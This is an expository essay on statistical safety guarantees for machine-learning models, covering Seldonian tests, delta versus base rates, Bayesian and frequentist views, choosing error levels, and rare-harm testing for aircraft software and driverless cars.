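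Chittepu and colleagues also tried five tolerances, from 0 down to −12 on their scale of harm scores, with one run at each. Their procedure returned a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no held-out safety test, returned unsafe models at the two strictest tolerances. The stricter tolerances make this comparison more demanding than the 30 runs, but they acknowledge that one run per tolerance is too few to estimate a failure rate.

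### Guarantees about the average

Some other methods guarantee only that harm is low on average. Many of these are conformal methods, which use past data to set a threshold so that future errors stay at a chosen level. Prinster and colleagues apply the idea to choosing a policy. They start with an existing policy that is known to be safe and a new one that may perform better but hasn't been tried. They limit the ratio of the system's probability of taking any given action to its probability under the old policy. Raising this limit lets the system move away from the old policy and behave more like the new one. Their algorithm raises the limit step by step and stops before the estimated harm, plus a safety margin, exceeds alpha, the level the user chose.

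They prove that the expected harm is at most alpha plus a correction, which is small if replacing one data point would barely change the limit that the algorithm chooses. The expected harm is an average over both the situations the system will face and the data used to set the limit. If alpha is 5% and the correction is negligible, a method could meet the guarantee by producing a policy with a 10% rate of harm for half of all possible data sets and a policy with no harm for the other half. The average is 5%, but the rate of harm exceeds 5% half the time. A Seldonian procedure with a tolerance of 5% and a delta of 0.05 may exceed that tolerance at most one time in 20.

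Each kind of guarantee implies a weaker version of the other. If a safe model's rate of harm is at most 5%, and a Seldonian procedure returns an unsafe model 5% of the time, the average rate of harm is at most 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100%, or 9.75%, even if all of the unsafe models' responses are harmful. This counts No Solution Found as a rate of at most 5%. Conversely, if the rate of harm averages at most 0.25% across data sets, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 5% for at most one data set in 20. A company could therefore get the Seldonian guarantee from a conformal method by setting alpha to 0.25%, but this would usually be far stricter than necessary.

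Average guarantees are popular because they allow less cautious behaviour from the same data. Prinster and colleagues compared several methods for removing doubtful claims from a chatbot's answers to medical questions, with the aim of keeping the proportion of false claims in the remaining text below a chosen level. Their own method, which controls the average, retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, gives a high-probability guarantee like the Seldonian one. Prinster and colleagues attribute its greater caution to the bounds that such a guarantee requires.

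They describe an average guarantee as natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about whether one action is safe in one situation. They cite Thomas and colleagues for stronger guarantees, which need more assumptions or more cautious bounds. But a Seldonian test doesn't show whether a single action is safe either, because g is usually an average too. A chatbot with a 4% rate of harm could respond harmfully to every question about one rare topic and still be safe by the company's definition. The Seldonian guarantee adds protection against drawing unlucky data. This matters most to a company that tests once and then uses the same model for a year. If a company recalibrates its system every day on fresh data, good and bad draws tend to balance out, and a guarantee about the average may be all it needs.

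## What delta does not say: the chance that an approved model is unsafe

People who use the company's model only get one that passed the test, so they want to know how likely a model that passed is to be unsafe. For a held-out test, delta limits how likely an unsafe model is to pass. These two probabilities can be very different. For example, most people with measles have a fever, but very few people with a fever have measles.

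People often mix up these two probabilities, a mistake called the inverse probability fallacy. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants. They found this and other misunderstandings in every group, including people with a lot of statistical training. The review gives no overall error rate because the studies asked such different questions.

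### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Getting from one probability to the other takes three numbers. Let π be the base rate, the share of candidates that are unsafe before any test. Let a be the chance that an unsafe candidate passes, and b the chance that a safe one passes. A fraction πa of all candidates are unsafe and pass, and a fraction (1 − π)b are safe and pass. So the unsafe share of those that pass is

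Pr( unsafe | passed ) = πa / ( πa + (1 − π)b )

The vertical bar means "given that", and the formula is a case of Bayes' rule. Delta limits a but not π or b.

Suppose 1,000 candidate models are each tested on their own fresh data, with delta set to 0.05. Suppose also that unsafe candidates pass 5% of the time, the highest rate this delta permits, and that safe ones pass 80% of the time. The counts below are averages.

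| Candidates that are unsafe | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Unsafe share of approved models | Unsafe approvals as a share of all 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 720 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 400 | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 45 | 80 | 36% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 8 | 86% | 4.95% |

The last column stays below 5% in every row, which is all that the guarantee requires. Yet in the bottom row, about six in seven approved models are unsafe. If every candidate were unsafe, every approved model would be too, and the guarantee would still hold.

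The rule is simpler in terms of odds, as *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out for medical studies. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by b/a = 0.80/0.05 = 16. If there is one safe candidate for every nine unsafe ones, the odds after a pass are 16 to 9, so the chance that an approved model is unsafe is 9/25, the 36% in the table.

A pass can therefore be uninformative even when delta is small. Suppose the company ignored its data, rolled a 20-sided die, and approved the candidate only if it rolled a 20. It would return an unsafe model at most 5% of the time, so it would satisfy a delta of 0.05. But safe and unsafe models would pass equally often, so a pass would not change the odds that the model is safe.

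A developer who doesn't know the base rate can still use the procedure's overall pass rate to limit the share of approved models that are unsafe. Unsafe approvals make up at most a fraction delta of all runs. If the procedure returns a model in a fraction r of runs, then at most delta/r of the returned models are unsafe. In the top row of the table r is 72.5%, which gives a limit of 6.9%. In the bottom row r is 5.75%, and the limit is 87%. Delta is therefore roughly a limit on the unsafe share of approved models when the procedure nearly always returns a model, but approval is very little assurance of safety when r is only slightly above delta. A company that runs the procedure once doesn't learn r, because r is a long-run rate.

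The table overstates a for most unsafe models, which pass far less often than delta allows. Suppose 90% of candidates have a true rate of 6% and the rest have a true rate of 3%. Under the exact binomial test, with its pass mark of 38, only about 1% of approved models would be unsafe. If 99% of candidates were at 6%, about 11% of approved models would be unsafe. The value of a is close to delta only when the unsafe candidates are barely over the limit, so the table's high percentages are most realistic when being over the limit matters least.

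### The parallel with false research findings

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). A researcher who tests whether a gene is linked to a disease reports a positive finding if the result is statistically significant, usually at a threshold of 0.05. That threshold corresponds to delta, and the study's power, which is the chance of detecting a link that exists, corresponds to b. If one hypothesis in ten is true and studies have 80% power, 36% of positive findings are false, as in the third row of the table. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* calls this share the false discovery rate and criticizes biomedical papers for almost never considering what determines it.

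Ioannidis needs less favourable numbers to get from 36% to "most". He argues that many fields have them, because their studies are small, they test many unlikely hypotheses, and bias turns some negative results into positive ones.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suppose. But they call his proof partly circular, because his model of bias weakens the evidence from every study so severely that even many studies combined can provide only modest support. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the findings in his examples range from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. He added that even without any bias, most findings from small or non-randomised studies would probably have less than an even chance of being true.

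The effect of bias in his model carries over to safety tests. Suppose that 5% of unsafe models pass because the judge can't recognise their kind of harm, and that the test is otherwise perfect. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, 45 unsafe models and all 100 safe ones pass, so 31% of approved models are unsafe, however many prompts the test uses.

Another criticism concerns the division of hypotheses into true and false, which *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces to the way doctors interpret diagnostic tests. Real effects vary in size, and so do true rates of harm. Suppose 900 candidates have a true rate of 5.5% and 100 have a true rate of 4%. About 8 of the 900 and 41 of the 100 pass the binomial test, so about 16% of approved models are unsafe, but each unsafe model exceeds the limit by only half a percentage point.

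Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accept the conclusion and show that replication helps a great deal. They cite a survey of genetic associations in which only 6 of the 166 that researchers had studied at least three times held up consistently. If the company requires a candidate to pass two tests on separate fresh data, each pass multiplies the odds by 16, for a total of 256. With 90% of candidates unsafe, the unsafe share of approved models falls from 36% to about 3%. (This works only if the candidate has to pass both times. Letting a failed candidate try again has the opposite effect.)

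Ioannidis says that the chance of a finding being true depends on how probable it was before the study. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objects that nobody knows that probability, and that the purpose of the study was to find out whether the claim is true. This objection applies to every calculation in this section so far. The company doesn't know, before the test, how likely its candidate is to be safe, so it could put the candidate in any row of the table.

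### Neyman's case for doing without a prior

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the modern theory of hypothesis testing with Egon Pearson in the 1930s, didn't think a test should supply the probability that a particular claim is true. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he describes the aim as "inductive behavior", meaning rules for adjusting our actions to what we observe. A good rule keeps the more important kind of error rare over a long series of decisions. On this view, a company that approves a model decides to act as if it were safe. The company needn't believe anything about that model, and its guarantee applies to the rule it followed.

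Which error matters more depends on who is asking. Neyman's example is a test of whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless additive, so it starts from the hypothesis that the additive is harmless and requires strong evidence to reject it. The consumer starts from the hypothesis that the additive causes cancer. A Seldonian safety test is like the consumer's test. It starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, and delta limits the chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true.

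The long run can consist of different tests, so it isn't imaginary even if the company releases only one model. Neyman considered a version of the objection that it is imaginary, and blamed it on unfamiliarity with the mathematics. The run can mix problems from astronomy, road traffic and rainmaking, and the frequency of the more important error, among the cases where it could occur, will still be close to the average of the levels that the researchers chose. A regulator who requires a delta of 0.05 for chatbots, tumour classifiers and insulin controllers can therefore expect at most about 5% of the unsafe ones to pass, without knowing how many are unsafe.

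Frequentists object to Bayesian methods because the prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing the data, can decide the answer. All four rows of the table describe a pass on the same test, and the result ranges from 0.7% to 86% only because the assumed base rate differs. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to assume a low base rate.

Neyman did not object to Bayes' rule where the prior describes a real frequency. He contrasts a government survey that estimates one fixed number, the average for a country's farms on one date, with a clinic that measures blood sugar for thousands of patients a year. The patients' true blood sugar levels vary, and if the clinic knew their distribution, it could use it to improve each estimate. The clinic usually has only imperfect measurements, but Neyman praises Herbert Robbins's "empirical Bayes" theory for showing how to use them.

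A company with a long record of similar candidates is like the clinic. If it knows that unsafe candidates pass 5% of the time and safe ones 80%, and 42.5% of all its candidates have passed, it can work out that half of all its candidates were unsafe. A company with a new kind of model is more like the government with its one survey, because it has no such record to work from.

### The Bayesian objection

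Critics raised the opposing view as soon as Neyman presented his theory of confidence intervals in 1934. The statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick" (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). He said that the method shows only that either the claim is true or something improbable has happened. To decide which, we have to judge how likely the claim was to begin with.

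A pass means that either the model is safe or an unsafe model got through a test that stops at least 95% of unsafe models. If 99% of candidates are unsafe, the second explanation is more likely. The procedure rarely errs across all runs, but most of those runs ended in No Solution Found, so its low error rate does little to help a hospital decide whether to use this particular model.

Bayesians also answer the complaint about priors by arguing that a company that releases a model after a pass is already assuming something about the base rate, and that it is better to state the assumption. The company may not need a precise figure. Suppose it will accept a 10% chance that an approved model is unsafe. With the numbers used in the table, a pass is good enough if at most 64% of candidates are unsafe, so the company only has to judge whether the base rate is above or below 64%.

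Another Bayesian objection is that the data can show a confidence statement to be misleading in the case at hand. In an example from Morey and colleagues, rescuers are looking for the hatch at the midpoint of a 10-metre submersible that has lost contact with its ship. Two bubbles rise from random points along the submersible, and the rescuers guess that the hatch lies between them. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the guess is right half the time, and the stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position.

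Suppose the bubbles are 9 metres apart. Every point on the vessel is within 5 metres of the hatch, so two bubbles on the same side of it could not be that far apart, and the hatch must be between them. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval between them contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. The 50% is correct as an average over all pairs of bubbles, but rescuers who have seen the bubbles would be foolish to rely on it.

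Suppose half of the company's candidates have a true rate of 3% and the other half have a rate just over the 5% limit. Of those that pass the binomial test, about 4.5% are unsafe. But the company also knows how many harmful responses its candidate gave. A candidate that gave 25 and one that gave 38 would both pass at the same delta, but the chance of being unsafe is about 0.05% for the first and 35% for the second. The second chance is much higher because a model just over the limit gives exactly 38 harmful responses 1.3% of the time, while a 3% model does so only 2.4% of the time.

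Neyman avoids the contradiction by refusing to attach a probability to any particular result. This is consistent, but it doesn't let the rescuers say anything about the particular bubbles they observed. Morey and colleagues know of only one other general way to avoid such contradictions, the Bayesian approach of always taking the observed data into account.

Some later frequentists want to treat a pass as evidence. *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) attributes to Neyman and the philosopher Karl Popper the view that a test supports a claim only if it would probably have exposed a flaw in it. This view can also be applied to the exact number of harmful responses. A model just over the limit would have given more than 38 about 96% of the time, and more than 25 well over 99.9% of the time, so a count of 25 is stronger evidence than a count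 of 38.

A Bayesian would say that the 96% still overstates the evidence for the model with 38 harmful responses, because it groups that result with much better ones that didn't occur. The frequentist can answer that the 35% came from comparing the model with one whose true rate is 3%. A model with a true rate of 4% gives exactly 38 harmful responses about 6% of the time, and comparing the candidate with that model makes the same result look considerably better. Choosing which safe models to compare it with again requires a prior. But on either view 38 is weaker evidence of safety than 25, so a company that publishes only the word "passed" is withholding useful information.

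### Using only part of a prior

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems have worked on this problem for decades. They need the probability that a particular system is safe, but they rarely have grounds for a complete prior. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a system met its design goal. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

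Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The claim to establish is that a car causes at most p deaths per mile, where p is the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The maker has aimed for a rate ε that is 100 times lower, and the assessor believes with probability θ that it succeeded. After n miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is at least

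θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

This applies Bayes' rule again, with a clean driving record in place of a passed test. The worst prior assumes that a car that met its goal only just did so, and that any other car is barely worse than a human driver. The second assumption makes a clean record as likely as possible for an unsafe car.

With θ at 90%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death to reach a 95% probability. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million. A classical test at 95% confidence doesn't use θ and needs 275 million, about the same distance as the formula gives when θ is close to 50%. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of 95% have different meanings. Classical confidence means that a car with a death rate above p would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car's rate is at most p.

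The chatbot company could use the same idea. Suppose it is 60% confident that its candidate's true rate is at most 3% and assumes nothing else about the rate. In the worst case, there is a 60% chance that the rate is exactly 3% and a 40% chance that it is just over the limit. If the model then passes the binomial test, the chance that it is unsafe is at most 3%. If the company's initial confidence was only 10%, this bound rises to 30%.

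The result still depends heavily on θ, so the assessor must be able to defend it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, on the record of similar systems, and on checks of simple backup mechanisms, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Less of this evidence is available for a language model. Stating a full prior instead would add assumptions, which can greatly affect the result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would require 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one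 in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those three probabilities, the assessor would require 46,861 demands without a failure.

Observed failures are harder to handle. If the company used its candidate's exact count of 25 harmful responses, the worst prior would put the 60% on a true rate of zero. The 25 responses rule out a rate of zero, so the favourable belief would give no support. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar case in which one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes accompany it. They say this result shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs can support, and they reject the objection that it is too conservative. The assessor can remedy this by finding evidence for a further belief, for example that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

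Evidence from an older version of a system can transfer poorly to a new one. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles it needs, and the maker then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the original did, because the assessor's strong belief that the car met its design goal applied only to the original version.

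## Choosing delta: data needed, safe models rejected, and whose values decide

The company set delta to 0.05 without giving a reason, and nothing in the mathematics required that value. The company could choose 0.01 or 0.001 so that unsafe models pass less often, but it would then have to collect more data or reject more safe models.

### What a smaller delta does to the pass mark

With Hoeffding's bound and 1,000 prompts, the margin is √(ln(1/delta)/2,000). Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the margin from 3.87 to 4.80 percentage points, so a passing model can give at most 2 harmful responses instead of 11. At a delta of 0.001, the margin is 5.88 points, which exceeds the 5% tolerance, so the company would reject a model even if all 1,000 responses were harmless.

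As a result, good models often fail. A model with a true rate of 1%, a fifth of the company's limit, passes about 70% of the time at a delta of 0.05, about 0.3% of the time at 0.01, and never at 0.001.

Much of the problem arises because Hoeffding's formula is loose, and Thomas and colleagues warn that bounds of this kind can require an impractical amount of data. The exact binomial bound has pass marks of 38, 34 and 29 at the same three values of delta, so the company could use a delta of 0.001 with the data it already has.

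### Confidence is cheap and a tight tolerance is dear

The smallest useful test approves a model only if every response is harmless. How many responses does it need? A model whose rate of harm is just over the tolerance, tau, gives m harmless responses in a row with probability just under (1 − tau)^m. The company wants this to be no more than delta:

(1 − tau)^m ≤ delta

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − tau), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

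m ≥ ln(delta) / ln(1 − tau)

| Tolerance | Delta 0.05 | Delta 0.01 | Delta 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Making delta 50 times smaller, from 0.05 to 0.001, multiplies the number of harm-free cases needed, m, by about 2.3, whereas making the tolerance, tau, 50 times smaller multiplies it by about 51. For small tolerances, m is roughly ln(1/delta)/tau, so it grows only with the logarithm of 1/delta.

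This is because, with a 5% tolerance, each additional harmless response multiplies an unsafe model's chance of passing by at most 0.95, so 45 more cut that chance at least tenfold. A delta of one in a million would take only 270 harmless responses, with no harmful ones. By then the company should worry much more about its judge and its choice of prompts than about an unlucky sample. But a tighter tolerance makes each harmless response less informative, because even a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts responds harmlessly to nearly all of them.

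Tight tolerances require even more data under Hoeffding's bound. For a tolerance tau, the bound requires ln(1/delta)/(2 tau²) harm-free cases, which is about 1.5 million instead of 2,995 when tau is 0.1% and delta is 0.05.

A very small delta can therefore accompany a loose constraint. Hoag and colleagues illustrate their software with a model that must give favourable decisions to similar shares of men and women, at a delta of 0.001. "Similar" means within 15 percentage points, so a model that approved 50% of men and 35% of women would meet the constraint. The 99.9% confidence is only that the gap is no larger than 15 points. Readers of a safety claim should usually check the tolerance before the delta.

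### Rejecting safe models

A test that allows no harmful responses needs little data, but it rejects many safe models. A model whose true rate of harmful responses is 3% gives 59 harmless responses in a row only about 17% of the time, so the test falsely rejects it about 83% of the time. With 135 prompts and a delta of 0.001, it would pass less than 2% of the time.

For a fixed number of prompts, lowering delta never makes false rejections less common. Both error rates depend on the same pass mark. Lowering the pass mark rejects some results that would have let an unsafe model through, but safe models produce those results too, and usually more often. The table shows this for the exact binomial test with 1,000 prompts.

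| Delta | Pass mark | Rejection rate, model at 3% | Rejection rate, model at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 3% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 38 | 6% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 34 | 20% | 81% |
| 0.001 | 29 | 53% | 96% |

The false-rejection rate depends on how safe the model is. For delta, the company can calculate a worst case, which is a model right at the limit. That model is also the worst case for false rejection, and the test rejects it more than 90% of the time at any delta in the table. So the company has to decide which safe models it most wants the test to pass. If it expects its candidates to be near 3%, a delta of 0.05 works well. If it expects 4%, the test rejects almost half of them even at a delta of 0.1.

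The harm from a false rejection depends on what stays in use after a result of No Solution Found. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on testing driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock point out that wrongly concluding that the cars are no better than human drivers could delay a beneficial technology and prolong the danger from human driving. They suggest that this error may worry people less than the opposite one, but still call it serious.

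More data reduces both errors. To use a delta of 0.001 and still reject only about 6% of models at 3%, the company would need roughly 2,200 prompts instead of 1,000. Here too, greater confidence requires relatively little extra data, at least when the candidate is well within the limit.

### Weighing the two errors

If the company can put rough figures on its beliefs and costs, it can calculate which delta to use. Let π be the chance that the candidate is unsafe, as before. Let f be the false-rejection rate at a given delta, C_U the cost of approving an unsafe model, and C_R the cost of rejecting a safe one. The expected loss is at most

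π × delta × C_U + (1 − π) × f × C_R

Suppose the company thinks its candidate has a 20% chance of being unsafe and, if it is safe, a true rate of about 3%. Approving an unsafe model would cost $20 million in harm to users, lawsuits and a recall. Rejecting a safe one would cost $1 million in delay and in the benefits users miss. With 1,000 prompts and the exact binomial test, the four values of delta compare as follows.

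| Delta | Loss from unsafe approvals | Loss from false rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $400,000 | $24,000 | $424,000 |
| 0.05 | $200,000 | $49,000 | $249,000 |
| 0.01 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.001 | $4,000 | $420,000 | $424,000 |

The best of the four is 0.01. The customary 0.05 is somewhat worse, and 0.001, the strictest, does no better than 0.1. The company doesn't need precise costs to choose 0.01, because with the same beliefs it remains the best of the four as long as an unsafe approval costs between about 14 and 145 times as much as a false rejection. Above that range, 0.001 is best.

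The table also shows when buying more data is better than adjusting delta further. With 2,200 prompts and a delta of 0.001, the expected loss falls to about $53,000. The company should collect the 1,200 additional labelled responses unless they cost more than $146,000.

The formula is crude. It assumes that every unsafe model passes as often as delta allows, which is true only of models barely over the limit, and that approving even one of those models costs the full $20 million. A more careful analysis would let the cost grow with the rate of harm. A Bayesian would drop delta and choose the pass mark that minimises the expected loss under the full prior.

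Delta still protects a company whose prior is wrong. At a delta of 0.01, the expected loss from unsafe approvals is at most $200,000 even if every candidate is unsafe.

This kind of calculation is compatible with the Seldonian approach because a person does it once, openly, before the algorithm sees the data. Thomas and colleagues intend their framework for cases in which a safety constraint matters strictly more than performance, and they say that the algorithm shouldn't trade one for the other. In their insulin example, the algorithm may not accept more low blood sugar in exchange for better average control. But whoever sets delta above zero still makes a trade, since a smaller delta would protect the patient more and improve the treatment less often.

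### Harms too rare to test for

An expected-loss calculation favours a very small delta when the harm is catastrophic, and a small delta requires little extra data. But the tolerance must also be very small, because nobody would accept a 5% rate of plane crashes or of working instructions for a biological weapon, and each tenfold cut in the tolerance needs about ten times as much data.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This strict limit is reasonable for a large fleet. Even at that rate, a given critical system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many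 such systems.

By the harm-free formula, showing that a system meets this limit at a delta of 0.05 takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. The test is still impractical at a delta of 0.5, which would let an unsafe system through half the time, because it takes about 79,000 years.

A Bayesian calculation hardly reduces the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with a particular kind of "complete ignorance" and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer must therefore see a billion hours of failure-free operation to give the system an even chance of surviving another billion. Someone who wants to reach that conclusion from a short test must already believe strongly that the system is reliable.

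*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by Butler and Finelli, shows how much testing is needed to control both errors. Their example is a system that may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of at least 10 billion hours between failures. Testers run 10,000 copies at once, replace any that fail, and stop after a set number of failures. If the system just meets its requirement, the first failure takes an average of 114 years to occur.

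That test would also be poor. If the testers set its threshold to reject a good system 5% of the time, it would accept a system ten times worse than the requirement more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that figure to about 1%, but takes 342 years. (Butler and Finelli start from the hypothesis that the system is good, so the error that delta limits is their beta, the "consumer's risk". False rejection is alpha, the "producer's risk".)

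A developer might try to avoid such a long test of the whole system by multiplying small probabilities. If a dangerous response has to get past two safeguards that each miss one in 10,000, together they would miss one in 100 million, provided they fail independently. Aircraft engineers tried this with several programs written by separate teams. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The same could easily be true of a chatbot and a filter trained on similar data. To check that they fail together only once in 100 million prompts, the developer would have to run the long test anyway.

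A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence in a new one. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives a probability of 11/12 that it succeeds again, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The formula assumes that the new product is just like the old ones.

A language model can be tested faster than an aeroplane, because the company can run thousands of copies in parallel and each prompt takes seconds. Suppose the company will tolerate a catastrophic response to one prompt in a billion, which at a million prompts a day means about one every three years. At a delta of 0.05 it needs 3 billion harm-free responses, which is expensive but conceivable. Judging the responses is harder. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a million, people will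 have to review about 3,000 false alarms, and if it misses a certain kind of catastrophe, no number of prompts will reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. They say cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now often whether the test equipment and the method for recognising failures can be trusted.

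### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Testing driverless cars can't be sped up in this way, because the test people find most convincing is driving on real roads. Kalra and Paddock get the previous section's figure of 275 million miles without a death from the harm-free formula, with the human death rate as the tolerance and a delta of 0.05. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At a delta of 0.5, which they say carmakers sometimes use for vehicle components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles. At 0.01 it rises to about 420 million.

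Those distances assume that nobody dies during the test. A car that is 20% safer than a human driver would still be involved in two or three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would nearly always fail. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test at the same delta needs about 5 billion miles to give this car an even chance of passing. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. For a car that is only 5% safer, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

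These larger figures rely on a normal approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry estimates for using it, because it is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes, and proposes a method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't undermine the main result, because the 275 million figure comes from an exact formula, and the expected number of deaths over 11 billion miles is about 99, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well.

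Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about that minimum distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* puts its total at 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But *Data*, an article on Waymo's safety figures in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was killed by another car. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one arguably counts. Counting it would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a doubtful benchmark for taxis that drove these miles on city streets.

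Waymo has much better evidence about less extreme harms. According to Clubic, Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, but the company didn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock explain that injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test that needs 275 million miles for deaths needs only 3.9 million for injuries. Testing a more common, related harm is often the best a developer can do, though what prevents the common harm may not prevent the rare one.

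Waymo also collected these miles while carrying the public, so it had to deploy its cars before it could run the test that was supposed to come first. Kalra and Paddock expected something like this and recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing has no single fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. A developer can establish a claim with some level of confidence, and the achievable combinations of claim and confidence depend on the system and the budget. If the required combination is out of reach, they think the honest choices are to deploy with limited confidence, not to deploy, or to set a weaker requirement. They call setting a weaker requirement a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and don't want engineers to hide it by stretching the evidence.

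### Who should decide how much error is acceptable

Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether such decisions can be kept out of science. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a machine isn't producing defective belt buckles. We should demand much more certainty about the drug, for ethical reasons. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

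Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable the hypotheses are and let other people combine those probabilities with their own values. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for treating animals but not children, so there is no single right standard for accepting that hypothesis.

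Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 95% has already accepted the claim that the probability is 95%, and could be wrong about it. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about it. He seems right about that, but his point doesn't help with the judgements scientists make before they have any probability to report.

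Heather Douglas focused on those judgements in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main case is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on different occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting the borderline cases as tumours risks excessive regulation, while not counting them risks harm to public health. Douglas concluded that values properly play a part when scientists choose a significance level, classify evidence and interpret results, wherever mistakes have foreseeable consequences for other people.

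Jeffrey's reply has limited force for a safety test, because approving a model is an action, and Jeffrey would agree that actions depend on values. His view does suggest a useful division of labour, in which an evaluator could publish that the model gave 31 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts and leave a hospital and a games company to apply different standards. But Douglas's point applies to the count of harmful responses itself. If the judge was unsure about ten responses and labelled them all harmless, the evaluator has already made part of the decision, and neither customer can see that.

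The Seldonian framework divides the work between the algorithm's designer, who must ensure that the guarantee holds for any permitted g and delta, and the user, who chooses both. Thomas and colleagues say this user could be nearly anyone, from a child with a LEGO robot to a scientist. Hoag and colleagues have in mind experts such as doctors and hiring managers, who know what counts as harm in their field but can't build the software. As in Jeffrey's position, the technical expert supplies a tool that works for many different values.

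The designer still makes some value judgements, such as whether to accept the approximation in Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues defend the t-test partly because high-risk medical research also relies on it. They call algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian" and ask designers to state the assumptions, so that users can at least find out what they are accepting.

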